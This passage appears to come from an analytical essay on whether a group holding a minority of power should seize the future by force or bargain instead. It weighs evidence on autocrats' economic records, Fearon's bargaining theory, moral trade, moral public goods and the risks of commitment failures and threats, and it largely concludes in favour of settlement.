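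Growth changed more after these deaths than it normally does from one period to the next. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five leaders in six, raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate for autocrats is 2.1 points, while they could not detect an effect among democratic leaders. They found large effects for autocrats who ruled without political parties, but none for those who ruled with them.

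On average, though, growth neither rose nor fell when a leader died. Under an unchecked ruler, a country's growth depended more on one person, and the successor was about as likely to do worse as better. A world ruler with no parties, legislature or foreign rivals would be less constrained than any leader in the study.

The optimist can still point to autocrats whose countries grew quickly, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore or Deng Xiaoping in China. It is hard to tell how much credit they deserve. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) borrowed a method that economists use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. They compared growth under each leader with growth in the region at the time and under the country's other leaders, then moved their estimate of the leader's effect towards zero to allow for luck. The correction was largest for leaders with short terms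 in countries with erratic growth.

For 602 of the 646 leaders who had ruled for at least three years and had complete data, the leader's estimated effect on growth was indistinguishable from zero. In simulations where the true effects were known, judging leaders by average growth during their time in office gave errors more than twice as large as assuming all leaders were equally good. Even the best method tested reduced the error from 1.5 percentage points to only about 1.3.

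Lee, Park Chung Hee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan passed the test. Deng didn't, partly because Chinese growth was so erratic and partly because the economy also grew quickly under most other Chinese leaders. Easterly and Pennings admit that their method gives too little credit to leaders like Deng who may have changed their countries permanently. Autocrats were no more common among the 44 leaders with clear effects than among leaders in general. Seretse Khama of Botswana scored highest. The study classifies him as non-democratic only because Botswana's average democracy score fell below the cutoff. Millemaci and colleagues mention Botswana as a new democracy whose leaders made farsighted decisions.

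*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020), which covers 133 countries between 1858 and 2010, reached a gloomier conclusion. Autocrats with unusually bad growth were more common than chance would predict, but autocrats with unusually good growth were not. Those with good growth seem to have inherited it, since growth was no faster in the five or ten years after they took power than it had been before, whereas growth fell after those with bad growth took power. In Zaire, average income dropped by at least half under Mobutu Sese Seko, who acquired a fortune of about $5 billion.

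Economic growth is also an easy test of a ruler's benevolence, because selfish rulers benefit from growth too. Millemaci and colleagues reasoned that unusually benevolent autocrats, if there were any, would do better on things that a selfish ruler would neglect. They combined six indicators, including equal access to health care and education and the priority given to public goods, into a measure of "long-term benevolence" for more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019.

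Growth rates varied more among autocracies than among democracies, as earlier researchers had found. But whatever level of benevolence one picks, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies reached it. Some autocracies do score well, and Singapore is near the top among countries outside the OECD, a group of rich countries. Still, Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth under autocrats is probably due more to self-interest than to benevolence. They acknowledge that some of their indicators are close to being features of democracy, although most of their results hold with a narrower set of three. They also can't rule out that the same kinds of society produce benevolent governments and become democratic.

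Most of these autocrats never held anything like the correct moral view, so the evidence bears more on l than on q. A much better dictator remains possible, but the evidence makes it hard to argue that past dictators have been good for their people on the whole, or that supporters could reliably pick out the good ones. Even with decades of data and hindsight, Easterly and Pennings couldn't tell whether a leader was good in nine cases out of ten.

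### Successors and permanent mistakes

A good ruler eventually has to hand over to somebody. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a serious Stoic philosopher, was succeeded by his son Commodus, who liked to fight as a gladiator. Jones and Olken's method could detect the effects of leaders only because successors often differ from the people they replace. When Samora Machel of Mozambique died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor came from the same party but moved towards free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the rebels. Economic growth averaged −7.7 per cent a year under Machel and 2.4 per cent afterwards.

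The victors might avoid this problem by building AI systems that preserve the founders' values forever, but such systems could also preserve bad values. A system that could have stopped Commodus from abandoning Marcus Aurelius's values could also have stopped Deng from abandoning Mao's. Mozambique and China both did better after a ruler died. China's growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after him.

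People who are right about morality can still make mistakes. They may be wrong about which digital minds are conscious, or about how to weigh two goods that they rightly think are both important. Suppose a mostly-great future depends on answering ten such questions correctly, and the victors have a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. They will get all ten right about 35 per cent of the time. A lock-in would make any mistake permanent. If later people can instead revise the answers, and each generation has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and correcting a given mistake, there is a 92 per cent chance that it will be corrected within fifty generations.

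Sensible victors would therefore lock in as little as possible. MacAskill thinks committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake, because we know almost nothing about what the best futures look like. He would rather aim for viatopia, his term for a state of society that can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests such a society would have a very low risk of catastrophe, many moral views flourishing side by side, and careful decisions about anything important.

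A group that won by force could try to set this up and then step down. The Roman general Sulla seized power, rewrote the constitution and retired, but a generation later Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. Victors who let many moral views flourish would also give up much of what they fought for, and they would have killed people for an arrangement that their opponents might have accepted in a negotiation.

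### A rough value for q

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the people who end up in charge sincerely hold the correct view and still want to act on it, a 70 per cent chance that their successors then keep that view, and a 50 per cent chance that they work out what it requires before making anything permanent. If success on all three steps brings nearly all the possible value and failure on any brings almost none, q is about 0.25. These are guesses, and an optimist who gives each step 90 per cent gets 0.73.

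If p is 0.13, d is 0.05 and defeat is as bad as extinction, a q of 0.25 makes fighting worth about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1. The optimist's figure for q makes it worth 0.09. Neither estimate includes the possibility that a sole ruler would have nobody else to contribute to moral public goods, which could lower q further.

### Goods that can't be imposed

The objections so far depend on the victors' own failings, but another applies even if they are wise, sincere and immortal. Some of the things that may make a future good, such as consent, sincere belief and self-government, seem impossible to give people by force. MacAskill says in a footnote that he doesn't discuss whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process, so his scores for futures leave the question open.

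Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. On that view, everyone under a benevolent world ruler would be unfree, however well the ruler treated them. Ronald Dworkin, in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), argued that nothing can make a person's life better unless that person endorses it. Forcing an unbeliever to pray adds nothing to his life even if prayer is valuable. (John Locke doubted that force could produce sincere belief in the first place.)

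People also seem to respond better to rules they have chosen. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had groups of students play a game in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the others. The groups voted on whether to add a penalty for taking advantage, but a computer sometimes ignored the vote and decided for them. The same penalty led to more cooperation when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. So even a ruler who cares only about results has some reason to ask people what they want.

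How much this lowers q depends on which moral view is correct. If hedonism is correct, a lack of freedom matters only when it feels bad, and the victors could presumably keep it from feeling bad. If self-government is one of many goods and makes up a tenth of the total value, losing it entirely would lower q from 0.25 to about 0.22. But if a future's value is the product of several factors, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, and imposed rule scores 0.3 on one of them, q would fall to about 0.07.

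The victors might reply that the loss is temporary, because people born after the war would grow up with the correct view and endorse it sincerely, and eventually nobody would remember being forced. The reply has some appeal, since everyone gets their first moral views from a society they didn't choose. But the victors would also control what later generations learned, and perhaps how their minds worked. The approval of people raised this way might mean as little as that of digital minds designed never to object to servitude.

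To find out whether people really agreed, the victors would have to let them hear the other side, let them say no, and accept the answer. The nine tenths of the world who had just lost the war might well vote for something else.

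## Working out what a bargain would yield

Before going to war, a group with a tenth of all power could ask what those with the other nine tenths would agree to. Victors who held a vote after the war would be asking the same question. If both sides prefer some set of terms to fighting, the group should compare war with those terms, not with getting nothing. The value of the future under those terms is b.

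### Why a costly war leaves room for a deal

Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that however a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. They can't know the result beforehand, but they can divide the prize according to their chances of winning. So it isn't enough to explain a war by saying that each side expected to gain more than it would lose.

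Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1 that they can divide however they like. If they fight, side 1 wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c₁ and c₂. Fighting is then worth p − c₁ to side 1 and 1 − p − c₂ to side 2. Both sides do better than they would by fighting if side 1 gets any share between

p − c₁ and p + c₂.

Fearon calls the range of deals that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. It exists whenever war is costly. In his example, two people have $100 to divide, or they can pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

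Now suppose the group with a tenth of all power has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 30 per cent of all resources. The winners would use the rest perfectly by their own standards, and neither side sees any value in what the other would do. Fighting is worth 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to the group and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the others. The group should therefore accept any share above 0.07, and the others should accept any deal that gives the group less than 0.37. If they evenly split the 0.3 that a war would destroy, each side gets 0.15 more than it would expect from fighting, so the group ends up with 0.22 and the others with 0.78.

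The group gets more than twice its share of power because the others expect to lose 0.27 from the destruction and the group only 0.03, so the others have more to gain from peace. If the two sides divided the savings in proportion to power instead, the group would get exactly 0.10. If a war would destroy only 5 per cent of resources, the range would shrink to between 0.095 and 0.145, and an even split of the savings would give the group 0.12. A group that gets good terms because of the damage it could do is also close to making a threat.

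The argument assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides disagree about it, and that they can divide what they are fighting over. A throne seems hard to divide, but Fearon notes that rulers can pay each other in money or land, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Even if only one moral view could shape the future, a peaceful lottery that gave the group a 10 per cent chance would be worth 0.10 to it, compared with 0.07 for a war with the same odds.

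Finally, neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks this is true of nearly all leaders, with Hitler a possible exception. If one side dislikes gambling, the range gets wider. Suppose the others' satisfaction rises with the square root of their share. Then, even if war destroyed nothing, they would accept as little as a guaranteed 81 per cent rather than fight for a 90 per cent chance of everything.

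### How strength sets the terms

A strong group has no more reason to fight than a weak one, though it can expect better terms. If the group had 60 per cent of all power and a 77 per cent chance of winning, it would value the same destructive war at 0.54, but a bargain that evenly split the savings from avoiding war would give it 0.69. An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, makes the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement, but not how likely war is.

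*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) applies Fearon's reasoning to people with different moral views. In one example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means getting rid of most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner control everything people could ever reach. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if they are equally strong, the race is worth 50 to each.

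They could do better by agreeing that the welfarists will remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. The welfarists would keep some of every species and add robot or simulated animals that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that both sides might value this at about 60. The gain comes from each side giving up what matters least to it, not from avoiding damage, since the race in the example doesn't destroy anything.

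In a second version, the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get a, the ecologists can get at most 100 − a²/100, so small concessions to the welfarists take very little from the ecologists. He then picks the settlement with Nash's bargaining rule, which maximises the product of what the two sides gain compared with fighting. The welfarists get about 34 instead of 20, and the ecologists about 88 instead of 80. If the welfarists had only a 10 per cent chance of winning, the same method would give them about 22 and the ecologists about 95.

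So the odds of winning matter even if nobody fights. Tomasik admits that this conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but he sees no way around it. Because the odds matter, a group that expects to grow should also be careful about settling early. He compares such a group to startup founders deciding whether to sell. They may get a better offer later, or their company may soon be worth less than the offer they refused, as happened to Groupon after it turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010.

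Tomasik also describes people who would rather gamble, because twice the resources are worth more than twice as much to them. For example, someone might think that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. If the group with a tenth thought this way, the war from the earlier example would be worth 0.1 × 0.7², or 0.049, to it. The smallest share it would accept is the square root of that, about 0.22, instead of 0.07. The others would still rather give up that share than fight, so a deal is possible. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare.

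### Trades between different moral views

Avoiding a war can't add more than d to what the two sides have between them, and d may be small. For b to be large, the sides probably have to trade. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to help the world's poor. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. He doesn't think animals matter morally, but would happily give up meat to send several hundred dollars a year to poor people. Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost.

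People can trade even when they disagree completely about an issue. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes gun control, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. The donations would mostly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective, each would see the two original donations as equivalent to only $500 for their own side. Each should therefore trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

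Opposing armies can cancel out in the same way. If the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of the two sides' forces, as in Tullock's formula, both could halve their forces without changing the odds. They could spend the savings on something they both value, provided each could check that the other had cut its forces.

People only need to expect a trade to be better by their own standards than what would happen otherwise to agree to it. If the group expects a future worth 0.07 from a war, it should prefer a deal worth 0.08, even though that future would still be very poor. Ord also leaves open at first whether a trade is good on the correct moral view. Two groups with mistaken moral views could help each other fill the galaxies with things that have no value or negative value.

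The most hopeful case is when the sides want different places. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the whole Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. If there are 20 billion reachable galaxies and the utilitarians are right, this bargain loses only one part in 20 billion of the achievable value, so b is almost 1. Even a war the utilitarians were certain to win would gain them only one more galaxy.

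How close b gets to 1 depends on how many other people want the distant galaxies. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a simple model in which people bid for them at an auction. "Easygoers" want only the Milky Way and its neighbours. That leaves the rest to "bodhisattvas", who want to fill space with the right kinds of flourishing beings, and "rivals", who want just as much space for something incompatible. If everyone starts with equal resources, and B bodhisattvas bid against R rivals, the future achieves this fraction of its possible value:

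B / (B + R)

If the group with a tenth are all bodhisattvas and everyone else is an easygoer, b is about 1. If another tenth are rivals, b is 0.5, and if the other nine tenths are all rivals, b is 0.1.

Today the easygoers would be a large majority, but great wealth could turn many of them into rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think the timing of the bargain matters. People might give up their claim to the galaxies in exchange for a comfortable life while they are still fairly poor by future standards, but they might refuse once they are extremely rich.

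### When both sides want as much as possible

If everyone has linear preferences and wants something different, a deal may be no better than a fight that destroys nothing. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the first is twice as powerful, it can get two thirds of all resources for certain through a deal, or a two-thirds chance of everything by fighting. Both agents value the deal and the fight equally, so neither gains from compromise.

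Groups with different goals could still trade if they needed different materials. For example, people who want to run happy simulations need stars for energy, while a paperclip maker needs planets with iron in them. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some people may be more patient than others, or more willing to take a galaxy that aliens might already occupy. Trades like these would help, but probably not enough to raise the outcome from a tenth of the possible value to most of it.

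A larger gain would require a hybrid good, which satisfies two views with the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Suppose the group with a tenth and the others with nine tenths each think that some hybrid is 80 per cent as good as their own favourite use of resources. The others can get 0.9 without a deal, so they will agree to put at most half of all resources into the hybrid. If they put in half, the group would get 0.4 instead of 0.1. Under Nash's rule, it would get 0.25. But if each side thinks the hybrid is only half as good as its favourite, neither gains from a deal.

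Such goods may be easier to find than they seem. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) describe an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange they have found. After some thought, the arborist realises she wants the seeds and the baker realises he wants the rind, so both can have nearly everything they want.

London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, people should expect to gain by working out their own values in more detail before they bargain. Suppose the baker values half an orange at 5 because he hasn't thought about which half. On reflection, he might value the rind at 9 and the rest at 1. The average is still 5, but now he can ask for the rind. The gain is an average, based on what people expect before they reflect, so an unlucky pair could discover that they both want the rind.

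Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If a good future is a narrow target, people with linear preferences may have the same problem, because a use of matter that is nearly the best on one view will probably be far from the best on another. The group and nine tenths of the world are therefore unlikely to find a hybrid that both rate at 80 per cent.

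### Goods that everyone wants a little

In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor argue that people with linear preferences could still gain enormously if they shared a weak interest in the same thing. They imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person most wants copies of himself, but also cares a thousandth as much about a shared good, such as civilisations full of happy people. Without an agreement, they would all make copies of themselves. If they all agreed to fund the shared good instead, each would get a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for him.

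Even with equal power, two people trading over a hybrid good can at most double what each of them has. To gain a hundredfold, people would have to find something nearly ideal on a hundred different views. A shared good doesn't have to be anyone's favourite, so the gains keep growing as more people join.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also work through a more detailed example. Person i's satisfaction is

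uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where xᵢ is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, yᵢ is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and there are either 10 billion people or a single ruler.

| Who controls the money | Basics | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
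| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When a person spends $x on basics, one more dollar on basics adds 1/(2√x) to their satisfaction, and one more dollar on copies adds 0.025. The two are equal when x is 400, so the ruler spends $400 on basics and the rest on copies. Ten billion people who don't coordinate do the same with their $10,000 each. If they coordinate, $10 billion goes into the shared good for every dollar each person gives up. That is worth 0.05 to each of them, twice as much as a dollar's worth of copies. So they stop making copies, cut their spending on basics to $100 each, and put the rest into the shared good. Each person's satisfaction rises from 260 to 505.

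Each person in the example cares 5 billion times as much about copies as about the shared good, so coordination works only if more than 5 billion people take part. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, in which case far fewer people would be enough. Either way, somebody, most likely a government that can tax people, has to stop them from leaving the cost to others.

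The example shows how force could make things worse even if the victors are no more selfish than anyone else. A ruler fully devoted to the correct view would fund the shared good without anyone else's help. But if power or time has weakened that devotion to a slight preference, the ruler will spend nothing on the shared good, whereas billions of equally selfish people might spend nearly everything on it.

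The result doesn't hold for some other preferences. People today often seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on good causes, regardless of how much good the money does. Someone who always gives away 5 per cent won't give more because others have agreed to match it, so neither coordination nor the spread of power makes any difference.

Spreading power can even reduce spending on the shared good if people's own wants run out. Suppose each person's satisfaction is

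uᵢ = min(1, xᵢ) + kg

where xᵢ is now everything that the person spends on himself, and k is a number between 0 and 1. With 100 units of resources, a sole ruler keeps 1 and spends 99 on the shared good. Ten people who coordinate each keep 1 if k is less than a tenth, which leaves 90.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also consider people whose satisfaction is xᵢᵃ + kgᵇ, with a and b between 0 and 1 (b here is an exponent, not the value of a bargain). Each extra unit they spend on themselves or on the shared good then adds less satisfaction than the one before. People who coordinate still spend the most on the shared good, but a sole ruler spends more than people who don't coordinate, because one person's wants are easier to fill than billions of people's. If coordination is impossible, this is a point in favour of concentrated power, and so possibly of force.

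On some theories of rational choice, people should treat their own decisions as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will decide. This could also lead a ruler with linear preferences to fund the shared good. If the ruler spends a dollar on something that all these minds value, that suggests many of them are doing the same. A ruler who accepts such a theory therefore has the same incentive as a member of a group that coordinates, provided such minds exist.

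None of this helps the future much if people share the wrong interest. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor mention that people might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave huge regions of space empty. People might also coordinate in smaller groups. A nationalist who cares 100 times as much about his country as about the good of everyone would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor are somewhat hopeful that if there are moral truths, many people will care at least a little about what is really best. But the best use of resources may involve minds so unlike ours that few humans want to devote resources to them.

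### A certain share or a chance of everything

One reader of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay thought they were right to worry that a handful of rulers might include nobody with the correct moral view, but possibly for the wrong reason. If one person in ten is right and ten people are chosen at random to rule, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them is right. But there is a 26 per cent chance that two or more are, and on average people who are right still hold a tenth of the power. Concentrating power therefore makes the result less predictable without making it worse on average.

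The reader argued that the unpredictability is bad if value is concave in the share of power that people with the correct views hold, meaning that each extra bit of power adds less value than the last. Concavity is likely if people can trade. A group with a tenth of all power might get the galaxies that nobody else wants, and ten times as much power couldn't make the future ten times better. The reply confirmed that this was the intended argument. It added that moral views that give less and less weight to extra good things tend to be especially sensitive to bad things, and that having more people in power might also mean more bad things.

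The same reasoning applies to a war, in which the group gives up a guaranteed tenth of all power for roughly a one-in-ten chance of all of it. If value rises with the square root of the group's share, and holding all power is worth 1, the guaranteed tenth is worth 0.32 and the gamble is worth 0.10, before counting anything the war destroys.

*The value of moral diversity* uses the auction model to estimate how many people should hold power. A bodhisattva needs a strong commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting and the right moral intuitions to start from. The essay's rough guesses about how common these are imply that between one person in four and one in a million qualifies. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another one in 10,000 is a rival. If 1,000 randomly chosen people hold power, the expected value is about 0.09, because usually none of them wants the distant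 galaxies for anything good. With 10,000 people it is 0.43, and with many more it approaches 0.5.

In the essay's simple models, the best number of people to share power is between 10,000 and a million, though this result depends heavily on guesses. The essay's best guess is higher, partly because the models leave out how unfair it is for a few people to hold all the power. The lower end of the range reflects the risk that one person among many might want to destroy everything and be able to. Even 10,000 is far more than the handful of people who would probably be in charge after a war.

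### Fighting and settling compared

Will MacAskill's best guess, which already takes trade into account, is that the future will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he had put the figure at less than 1 per cent. Arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise it to nearly 10 per cent, and he lowered it slightly after further analysis. The estimate leaves out s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, which he calls a big caveat.

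This estimate averages over futures in which people bargain successfully, futures in which someone seizes power, and futures in which hardly anyone has the correct view, so b could be a good deal higher. If people reach a working bargain in a quarter of these futures and the others are worth nothing, b would have to be between 0.2 and 0.4 to give MacAskill's average.

For the group with a tenth of all power, the comparison depends on what the others want. The table uses the earlier estimates of 0.13 for p and 0.05 for d, and treats defeat as no better or worse than extinction. It assumes that the group would use its resources from a settlement as well as it would use everything after a victory, so q affects both. The group would do better to fight if the chance of a settlement proving worthless, for example because the deal breaks down, is higher than the figure in the last column.

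| | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.73 | q = 1 | Fighting is better if the deal fails more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | – |
| Settle: everyone else wants all the resources they can get | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 17% of the time |
| Settle: rivals take half of the distant galaxies | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 75% of the time |
| Settle: everyone else is content with the Milky Way | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 88% of the time |

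The first kind of settlement includes no trade. The group gets what it would expect from a war plus half of the savings, which comes to 15 per cent of all resources. Settling is better than fighting at every value of q, because a group that would waste half of what it conquered would presumably also waste half of what it got in a deal. War would be better only if the group would use total power at least 1.2 times as well as it would use its share, or about eight times as well if the others are content with the Milky Way.

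The group would probably use total power less well than a share of it. People who share power have to listen to equals who disagree with them, while a sole ruler may hear only flattery. If q is 0.25 for unchecked victors, but the group would achieve half of the possible value with its share when rivals can criticise it, then even the settlement without trade is worth 0.07, compared with 0.03 for fighting.

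Changing l has less effect than one might expect, because it can change the values of fighting and settling by similar amounts. Suppose the others would do something slightly good with their resources, so that a future entirely under their control is worth 0.05. That adds about 0.04 to the value of fighting, since the group usually loses. It also adds about 0.04 to the value of settling without trade, since the others keep 85 per cent of everything. If they would do something slightly bad instead, both values fall by similar amounts. Defeat is an extra reason against war only if the victors would treat the world worse than they would have in peace, for instance out of revenge.

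Someone who used MacAskill's 5 to 10 per cent as the value of b could still find a case for war, since at q = 1 fighting is worth 0.12, more than the top of his range. But this requires being very confident about what the group would do with everything while being very pessimistic about what it would do with a part. If q is 1, the group could achieve 0.10 just by using its own tenth well, without any trade. For b to be much lower, the bargain itself would have to go wrong, for example because other people took the group's share or carried out threats against it.

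## Finding where bargaining fails and force might do better

The group with a tenth of all power usually does better by settling than by fighting, if the settlement works. But a deal can break down, or it can hold and still lead to terrible things. If everyone else wants all the resources they can get, a 17 per cent chance that the deal turns out worthless is enough to make war the better choice. People who think compromise is naive usually have a particular failure in mind, and the group can check for several of these before signing.

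### Promises that nobody can enforce

Bargaining between states can fail because no court can hold them to their promises. Many researchers instead explain wars by ignorance, since two sides that misjudge each other's strength may fail to find a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks ignorance can't explain some of the longest wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength fairly well. In 1939, more knowledge made war more likely, because after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British ministers became surer of what he wanted and that they wouldn't give it to him.

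Powell attributes the failure of bargaining to shifts in power. Suppose two sides share something valuable every year, and one of them is about to become much stronger. To stop the other side from attacking while it still can, the rising side would have to promise it generous shares for years to come. But the other side expects that the rising side will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong, so it attacks now.

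In a simple version, the rising side's chance of winning a war goes up from p to p + Δ after one round and then stays there. The declining side can fight at once and expect (1 − p)(1 − d) of the total. If it waits, the rising side can soon demand (p + Δ)(1 − d), because that is what it would expect from a war by then. If both sides care about later rounds almost as much as the present one, the declining side prefers to fight when

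Δ(1 − d) > d.

So war breaks out when the coming shift in the odds is worth more than what the war would destroy. There is some evidence that real wars follow this pattern. According to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, wars between 1816 and 2001 were more common when there were signs that a large shift in power was coming.

Suppose the group's odds of winning are about to fall from 10 per cent to 4 per cent because its rivals have nearly finished a new weapon. The group should fight if a war would destroy less than about 5.7 per cent of all resources, so the earlier estimate of 5 per cent (d = 0.05) is just low enough. Even if its odds were about to fall to zero, it should fight only if a war would destroy less than about 9 per cent.

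The others have more to fear from a group that is growing stronger. If its chance of winning a war were about to jump from 10 per cent to 50, they would rather fight now, even if the war destroyed as much as 28 per cent of everything. But this holds only if the change is sudden. If patient saving produced the same rise over 110 years, the group's chance would grow by less than half a percentage point a year. The group could then keep the others satisfied throughout, unless a war would destroy almost nothing.

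Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, territory that affected who would win the next war. A deal that gave one side most of the world's computing power would have the same problem. Drawing lots doesn't help if the loser can reject the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

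Advanced AI might make promises easier to enforce. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in a Forethought essay that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. The sides might build AI systems whose only goal is to carry out the agreement, and give them enough power to do it. In Forethought's podcast episode *AI for Civilizational Sanity*, researchers discuss the possibility that AI inspectors could check whether a rival is secretly arming without revealing the rival's other secrets. They also discuss whether better coordination tools would help honest cooperation more than collusion. The other nine tenths could use the same tools to unite against the group.

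All of this has to be working before power shifts, and both sides have to trust it. If neither side can tell whom an AI system really serves, a contract that relies on the system is no safer than a promise. The group should ask how much either side could gain by breaking the deal before anyone could stop it, and whether that gain is more than a war would destroy.

Guarding a deal can also take a lot of resources. Powell points out that removing a threat by war may use up less than deterring it forever. Suppose the group has a one in ten chance of winning a war, its share under a deal is also a tenth, and both sides have to spend a tenth of their resources on weapons for as long as the deal lasts. The deal is then worth 0.09 to the group, while a war that destroys a twentieth of everything and lets the winner disarm is worth 0.095. Force has a real advantage here, but it disappears if the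 winner has to stay armed against rebels.

### Threats that somebody carries out

Extortion could cost the group most of its share, but executed threats could do far more damage. Suppose a fraction t of all resources goes to carrying them out in the worst possible way, a unit of bad counts w times as much as a unit of good, and all other resources go to the best possible use. The value of the future is then

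(1 − t) − wt.

The first term falls because the resources no longer do any good, and the second term is the harm they do. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, t is 1 per cent. If good and bad weigh equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value. If bad things weigh 100 times as much as good things, the future becomes slightly worse than extinction.

| Resources spent on executed threats | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
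|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.899 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.45 | −4.05 |

The value of w could be high even on a moral view that isn't unusually gloomy, because terrible things might take far fewer resources to make than equally good ones. Some moral views, though, add up the good and the bad before applying a cap. If bad things don't weigh much more than good ones on such a view, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly-great future is still likely.

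The group has less room for error than the table suggests, because its settlement may not be worth much. If nobody wants to trade, settling is worth only about 0.025 more than fighting, even if the group would use everything perfectly. Executed threats would cancel that advantage if they took 0.025 per cent of all resources at w = 100, or 2.5 per cent at w = 1.

This comparison assumes that a war would end threats. A complete victory by either side might do that, since nobody would be left to make them. But an army about to lose everything has more reason to threaten something terrible than a neighbour with a comfortable share. If it carried out the threat, l would be negative, and the group would probably be on the losing side anyway.

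Nobody has a good estimate of t. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in much depth. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

In their 2026 Forethought paper on moral public goods, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also worry that when people cooperate because they care about the same things, an extortionist may be able to threaten them with one thing they all dislike. They don't expect the cooperators to end up worse off overall by their own standards. But people who mainly want to prevent bad outcomes would bear much of the risk and get little of the benefit.

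To tell a threat from a trade, the group can ask whether the other side would still want to do what it proposes if nobody objected. Someone who wants a galaxy for himself would still take it, but someone who plans to mistreat animals only because Bob will pay to prevent it is making a threat, and would lose interest if Bob stopped caring.

### Victims who have no say

A deal can be good for everyone who makes it and terrible for others. The range of deals that two sides prefer to war depends only on what they want. In 1787 the delegates who wrote the United States Constitution kept the Southern states' support partly by agreeing that, for twenty years, Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people, who had no vote on the matter.

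Animals are in a worse position because they can't even rebel. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, by Moorhouse and MacAskill's count, and chickens have nothing to offer in return for better treatment. Digital minds that never object could end up in the same position.

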